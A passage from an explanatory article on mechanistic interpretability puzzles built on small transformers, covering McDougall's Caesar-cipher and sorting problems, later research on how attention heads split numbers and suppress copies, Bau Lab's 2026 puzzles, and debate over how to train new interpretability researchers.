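With $a = 20$ and $b = 0.5$, the model classifies every sequence of up to 20 numbers correctly, but often with low probability, so its loss is high. If the total is zero, the model gives "zero" a probability of only 45%, though that is still the highest of the three. If the total is 1 after 20 numbers, "positive" gets 57%. Raising $a$ to 200 and $b$ to 5 changes none of the answers but increases these two probabilities to about 99%.

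Confidence near zero therefore requires large weights in a circuit without an MLP layer. McDougall trained his model with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and this may be why the model learned to use the MLP layer. Setting the weights by hand involves no such penalty. Wilhelm's circuits may differ from this simplified one, but the calculation shows that the task doesn't require neurons. McDougall's description of the six neurons is still right for the model he trained. If ablating them lowers accuracy, that is evidence only that this model relies on them.

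### January: the Caesar cipher

McDougall posted no problem in December. In January he posted a model that reads text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter forward through the alphabet by the same number of places. With a shift of 3, "the" becomes "wkh". The model predicts the shift, from 0 to 25, at every position in the text, and the right answer is the same throughout. It has two layers with two attention heads each and no MLP layers.

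For the first time McDougall offered a choice of difficulty. All three versions have the same task and architecture, and differ only in the text:

| Mode | Text |
|---|---|
| Easy | The 100 most common three-letter words, drawn as often as they occur in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* |
| Medium | The same 100 words, each equally likely |
| Hard | Random passages of web text, in lower case with common punctuation |

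The easy and medium versions have a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the 26 letters and a space. The cipher leaves spaces unchanged, so the encrypted text still shows where each word begins and ends.

Two remarks in McDougall's post don't fit this model. He repeated November's comment that MLPs would be a challenge, although January's model has none. In the same sentence he predicted that the problem would be easier than some of the others, so that prediction may also be left over from November. He also wrote that later positions would be easier for the model because its attention is bidirectional. But bidirectional attention would let every position attend to the whole text, so the last position would have no advantage over the first. Later positions are easier when no position can attend to those after it, as in the other models of the series. Solvers could find out whether the attention is bidirectional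 by checking whether any position attends to a later one.

#### Two ways to find the shift

The classic way to break a Caesar cipher is to count letters. The most common letter in English is e, so if h is the most common letter in a long coded text, the shift is probably 3. Wilhelm later hand-built a transformer that uses this method, and credited McDougall with the problem. In Wilhelm's *LLM Foundations (early book draft)*, the model needs only one attention layer. The embedding gives each of the 27 tokens its own channel, with a 1 in that channel and 0 everywhere else. Equal attention then averages these vectors, as in November's model, which gives the letter frequencies in the coded text.

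The unembedding compares these frequencies with the ones to expect under each shift. Write $f$ for the observed frequencies and $p_r$ for the expected frequencies under shift $r$. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert f - p_r \rVert^2 = \lVert f \rVert^2 + \lVert p_r \rVert^2 - 2\, f \cdot p_r.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $r$, and neither does the second, since a shift only rearranges the same 26 frequencies. The closest match is therefore the shift with the largest $f \cdot p_r$, and a transformer can compute that product directly as a logit. The whole method is an average followed by one matrix multiplication.

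Wilhelm's circuit solves the task but doesn't explain what January's model does. That model has four heads in two layers, and in the easier versions it could also use the words themselves. A shift changes the letters of a word but not the distances between them. For example, "the" shifted forward three places is "wkh", and in both, the second letter is 12 places back from the first and the third is 3 places back from the second. A head in layer 0 could combine neighbouring letters, and a head in layer 1 could use the combination to identify "the" and work out the shift. Three letters allow 676 such patterns and the vocabulary has only 100 words, so a single word will often be enough to determine the shift. It won't always be enough, because some words are shifted copies of each other, such as "add" and "bee", which are one place apart.

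A solver could distinguish the two methods by scrambling the letters of a coded text, which keeps the letter counts the same but breaks up the words. The model's predictions would get much worse if it used the order of the letters, but would hardly change if it relied on counts. The easy and medium versions might give different results, because learning particular words helps a model more when they are very common, as "the" is.

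Even a model that counts letters might be hard to recognise as one. Wilhelm points out that almost any embedding can support the frequency method, and that giving each letter its own channel mainly helps the human reader. A trained model is likely to spread the same information over its channels in some arbitrary way, so a solver looking for 26 separate letter counts might find none.

January's problem is the last in McDougall's sequence, and he doesn't seem to have published a solution to it. In a March 2026 meeting transcript (Bau Lab, 2026), a speaker who became enthusiastic about interpretability through the puzzles recalled that McDougall made only a few of them "before he got busy with his job".

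## What solvers and researchers did with the problems, 2024 to 2026

### How the sorting model learns to divide the numbers

McDougall had found that the two heads in October's sorting model handled different ranges of numbers, but a finished model doesn't show when that division arose or whether another training run would repeat it. To find out, Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same kind of model after the series ended and followed it through training. They trained their standard version, which had two heads, on 150,000 lists of ten numbers.

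They wanted to know whether vocabulary splitting was a simpler solution than the alternatives. As their main measure of complexity they used the local learning coefficient, which depends on how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the trained ones. Write $V(\varepsilon)$ for the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

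$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take a model with a single weight $w$. If its loss is $w^2$, the acceptable settings lie within $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ of zero, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If its loss is $w^4$, they lie within $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the first range is 0.02 wide and the second 0.2. A model with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision. Estimates of the coefficient are rough, and only comparisons between stages of training are reliable.

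In about the first hundred steps, the model learned to sort, and its coefficient rose quickly. During the plateau that followed, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Then the heads divided the numbers into separate blocks, and both the loss and the coefficient fell.

Splitting doesn't depend on weight decay, the penalty on large weights that would otherwise be an obvious explanation for a move to a simpler solution. In a model trained without it, the coefficient still dropped sharply while the heads were splitting the numbers, between about steps 2,000 and 10,000. The division was less clear in this model, especially above 20, but its loss was the lowest of all the models trained. Splitting may not account for the whole drop in complexity, because a model with one head, which can't divide the numbers between heads, also showed a slight drop.

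Three training runs from different random starts gave similar results, though the number of blocks varied by up to one. A solver in October could therefore have expected the numbers to be divided in some way, but probably not that head 0.0 would take 28 to 37.

The retrained model also supports McDougall's explanation of the errors on lists with large gaps. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK tables into nine regions by the blocks containing the current number and the next one. Five regions covered about 99% of the training examples, with an average loss of 0.02 to 0.04. The loss was 0.30 to 0.62 in three regions that matter only for large gaps, each with less than 0.5% of the examples. In the last region, which never came up in training, larger numbers wrongly got more attention than smaller ones.

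### What the gaps between numbers change

Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with wide gaps until the average gap fell from about 4.7 to about 2.2, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model first split the numbers into more, smaller blocks. One head's blocks then shrank until that head switched to copy suppression, attending to the same numbers as the other head but lowering their logits where the other head raised them.

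They argue that the blocks are smaller because closely spaced numbers need steeper attention scores. If a head's score falls by $g$ for each unit increase in the number, two candidates $\delta$ apart differ in score by $g\delta$. If the gap halves, the head needs twice the slope to tell them apart equally well, and it can produce a steeper slope over a short range than over a long one. In the models that split their vocabulary, the slope times the average gap stayed nearly constant while the average gap varied about tenfold. This supports the idea well, although they did not test it by changing the slopes directly.

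In 2023, McDougall and colleagues had described copy suppression in GPT-2, an early language model, where it seemed to reduce overconfidence. It did the reverse in the sorting model, where ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but made the predictions less confident and the loss slightly higher. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy suppression calibrates the copying head in both cases, and that a model which is always right gains from more confidence. This is plausible, but they did not trace how a head that lowers the logits of the numbers it attends to favours the right one. The two cases also differ in structure, since GPT-2's suppressing heads come after the copying heads and can use their output, while the sorting model's two heads work in parallel.

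The average gap alone doesn't determine the outcome. In another set of experiments, Urdshals and Urdshals kept it almost fixed and changed how much the gaps varied:

| Gaps allowed in the lists | Average gap | Variance | What the second head does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | Almost nothing |
| 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy suppression |
| 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy suppression |
| 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Handles its own blocks of numbers |

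They conclude that a second head is useful when the data is varied, that weight decay shrinks it to almost nothing when the data is very uniform, and that copy suppression appears in between. But lists of ten numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 produced copy suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with almost the same average and variance left one head doing all the sorting. The length of the lists or the shape of the distribution must matter too.

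### Scores, write-ups and proofs

Someone learning interpretability faces the more basic problem of telling whether an explanation is right. Acelas thought there were several good ways to learn the subject, but that many lacked a concrete goal by which learners could know they had succeeded. He based his alternative on cybersecurity's "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a system to recover a hidden string of text. Players and onlookers can see immediately whether someone has found it, and employers use the contests when hiring.

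Acelas set two harder challenges besides the repair of McDougall's palindrome model, and a website scored all three automatically. In one, a three-layer model adds binary numbers of one or two digits. Solvers could run it only on inputs of up to 9 tokens, but had to predict its answers on inputs of 24 tokens, where it does a related but different task. In the other, a four-layer model nearly always copies every second token of its input. Acelas trained it to make five exceptions, each triggered by a pattern such as every token being a multiple of 3. Each pattern covered about 10,000 inputs, a tiny share of the total, and solvers had to write a function that gave the right output for hundreds of them.

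McDougall could use his write-ups to reward discoveries that a score based on comparing predictions would miss. Vlad K won in October for explaining why the model sorts closely spaced numbers correctly despite its odd attention patterns. Such a score would have given him no credit for this, because someone who assumed the simple rule would predict the same answers. But a judge can be persuaded by a well-presented explanation that is wrong.

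Scores also have a weakness, because people may reach them without understanding the model, as somebody did with Casper's image network. Besides banning gradient descent, Acelas barred solvers from running large batches of inputs to search for exceptions, though he admitted that this rule was hard to define. He had made only preliminary attempts at the two harder challenges and warned that they might be impossible with existing tools.

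In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test than either. They took explanations of how a small transformer picks the largest of several numbers and turned them into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long. An explanation of the mechanism can shorten the proof by covering many inputs at once. They tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starts, and shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Such a proof would be too much to ask of most beginners, but it gives "understanding" a measurable meaning.

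### The puzzles at David Bau's lab

When David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University revived McDougall's format in April 2026, it chose the same task, finding the largest number in a list. A lab member had explained the reasons for the revival at a lab meeting in March. Many students email the lab wanting to do research with it. A puzzle lets them try the work, and their submissions give the lab some idea of what they can do. The starter notebooks also introduce people to NNsight, software for inspecting and changing a model's internals. But the lab member saw the puzzles mainly as teaching material, because people can basically understand models this small, while they never fully understand real ones.

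Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) offered two models, both 100% accurate and without MLP layers. The easier one has a single layer and reads numbers from 0 to 9. A head could solve this task by attending most to the largest number and copying it, but repeated smaller numbers can together draw more attention. In a list of nine 8s and one 9, if the attention score for 9 is 2 higher than for 8, the 9 gets only $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or about 45%, of the attention, and a head that simply copies will predict 8. With a difference of 4, the 9 gets 86%.

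In the harder version, the numbers run from 0 to 99, and each one is two tokens, a tens digit and a ones digit. Attending to the largest digit no longer works, because in a list with 39 and 41 the largest digit is the 9 in 39, the smaller number. The model has two layers and must somehow combine each number's two digits before it can compare whole numbers.

Solvers had until the end of the month to send in an explanation with plots, as in McDougall's series. The lab did not score submissions automatically. It asked for a clean notebook that reads like a presentation, separate from the one used for exploring. Someone at the March meeting asked whether the team would solve the puzzles before releasing them and got a noncommittal answer. Arditi, one of McDougall's winners in 2023, hosts the models for both of the lab's puzzles.

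#### Counting distinct letters in May

Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) examined how a model counts the different letters in a sequence of ten letters from a to j. The model has two layers with four heads each and 9,600 parameters. It has no MLP layers, and its only information about position comes from the rule that a token can't attend to later ones.

Eric Enouen's solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, divides the ten letters into four groups, each with its own head in layer 1:

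| Letters | Head | How the model registers them |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1.0 | The head looks for b directly |
| f | 1.1 | The head looks for f directly |
| a, d, g, h | 1.2 | Layer 0 leaves a record of them at later positions |
| c, e, i, j | 1.3 | Layer 0 writes them to the answer position, where they change the head's query |

Each head adds one to the count for every distinct letter it detects. In the sequence a b b c a f c a b c, each of the four heads detects one letter, so the model outputs 4.

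Repeats don't add to the count, and attention makes this easy because its weights always sum to 1. The same constraint kept November's model from computing a running total. If a head attends only to b and the sequence contains three of them, each gets a third of the attention, so the head's output is the same as for a single b.

In layer 0, b attends only to itself or to the start marker, and no other letter attends to b. Head 1.0 then attends to b if there is one and to the start marker otherwise, and the difference between its outputs in these two cases moves the answer up by one. The mechanism for f is similar but less clean, since f gives only 62% of its layer-0 attention to itself. When there is no f, head 1.1 attends to d, g and h instead.

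The second group uses one layer-0 head per letter, with head 0.0 attending to a, 0.1 to h, 0.2 to d and 0.3 to g. Once one of these letters has appeared, every later position except those holding b or f attends to it and records it. The last such position therefore holds the complete record, which head 1.2 reads. The model stayed 100% accurate when Enouen forced head 1.2 to attend only to that position, but accuracy fell to 0.2% when he forced it to attend to the first such position instead.

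The model handles c, e, i and j by subtraction. Without these letters, head 1.3 attends from the answer position to the start marker, which pushes the answer towards low counts. Each of the four letters adds a vector to the answer position that points in almost exactly the opposite direction to the head's usual query, so the head attends less to the start marker and the count goes up. This is composition through the queries. As the number of these letters goes from zero to four, the score for attending to the start marker falls from 19.2 to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6. The first drop is nearly three times as large as the others, yet each letter raises the count by about one, presumably because converting scores into attention weights evens out the difference.

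Enouen tested the four-way division by replacing each layer-1 head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing the head's letters and stayed at 100% on the others. The predicted count fell by about the number of different letters in the head's group. This is strong evidence for the division because it confirms which sequences fail and roughly by how much. An ordinary ablation might show only that every head matters.

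Heads had already split the vocabulary between them in August's and October's models, so this seems to be common in small transformers with several heads. The groups of one, one, four and four letters are as hard to predict from the task as August's groups were.

After May's puzzle, the lab announced a summer break and said it would return in September 2026, but no new puzzle seems to have appeared by early December.

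### Whether the puzzles trained anyone

Several of McDougall's best solvers went on to do interpretability research. Arditi led a 2024 study that found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Connor Kissane, August's other winner, led work that year on breaking attention layer outputs down into interpretable features. Wilhelm co-wrote a paper on a related method for a 2024 workshop, wrote up a solution to the Bau Lab's April puzzle, and now advises a training programme based on ARENA's curriculum.

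These careers are consistent with the puzzles teaching people useful skills, but also with the puzzles attracting people who were already on their way into research. Someone who can rewire a trained transformer by hand, as Wilhelm did, probably has most of the skills the series was meant to teach. Nobody seems to have followed up the solvers who sent in weaker work or gave up, and there is no comparison group of similar people who never tried the puzzles.

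The lab member who explained the revival gave more direct testimony. They came across McDougall's series while first learning interpretability, and said that was when they "fell in love with" working out what goes on inside models. They also called the puzzles a very good way to apply what one had read. This is better evidence that the series motivated someone than that it made them more skilled. The transcript labels every speaker "David Bau", and this one could well have been Arditi, a former winner who hosts the new models, so this may not be a separate case.

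ARENA has trouble measuring its own effect, although it surveys participants at the start and end of the course. A team member who posts as JamesH wrote in a discussion that they had compared applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, and that attending did seem to affect what people did next. But he conceded that the cause might be the prestige of having attended, and ARENA has not published the comparison. There is no evidence even this strong for the effect of the monthly problems.

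### Exercises, research projects and AI assistants

That discussion followed *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, which was online by mid-January 2026. Its author, a research manager at MATS who had been a student and a teaching assistant at ARENA, wanted to replace most of the course with four one-week research projects. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with right answers and automatic tests. The author argued that such exercises leave out decisions researchers have to make, such as how to design an experiment, and that a shortage of skill in making them is what holds new researchers back.

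A former participant who had since completed MATS agreed, saying that solving specific problems had done little to improve their research and that most of the valuable material would fit into a week. AI coding agents strengthened the case because they can handle many of the technical details that fill the exercises. The confidence and contacts gained from attending had helped this person most.

JamesH accepted that research projects might well teach more to people who already know the material, but he objected that few people manage to learn it alone, so a course that required it might struggle to find applicants. Other programmes already offered research projects, while fewer taught the basics. Another commenter expected students to be rusty and to lose hours to software problems, which would leave little of a single week for research.

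Lester, who had worked on ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, also wanted the projects as a next step after a taught course. ARBOx participants rated it 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills, much higher than for its value as a credential. He noted that such ratings can mislead. They also don't show whether the same people would have learned more from four weeks of projects, which is the main disagreement.

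McDougall's problems fall somewhere between the two kinds of training. They have no automatic tests, and solvers decide for themselves what to measure and when an explanation is good enough, so the proposal's complaint applies to them less than to ARENA's exercises. But solvers still don't choose the question, and they know in advance that the model does its task well. AI assistants also create a problem for the Bau Lab, because a student can ask one to write the code, make the plots and perhaps find the mechanism. The lab can therefore learn less about the student from a polished notebook than McDougall could have in 2023. The exercise can still teach students who do the reasoning themselves.

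A separate argument is about whether toy models are worth studying. Urdshals and Urdshals defended them in 2025 with the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks of very different sizes develop some of the same mechanisms. Their example gives the hypothesis mixed support, since copy suppression appeared in both GPT-2 and the sorting model but had opposite effects on confidence. They too advised caution about applying their results to larger models.

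In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, argued that researchers had put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC thought the field was not close to fully understanding even these models, the largest of which has about a seventh as many parameters as the Bau Lab's May model. ARC's standard is more demanding than that of the lab member who said that people can basically understand the puzzle models. By ARC's standard, Enouen's account might still be incomplete, even though its predictions about the ablations were correct.

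The Bau Lab uses both kinds of training. In its spring 2026 course (Northeastern University, 2026), teams of graduate students aimed to write publishable papers on how large language models represent concepts from fields outside computer science. Each team had a mentor from the lab. Students had to know deep learning and Python already, whereas the puzzles were open to anyone with a web browser.
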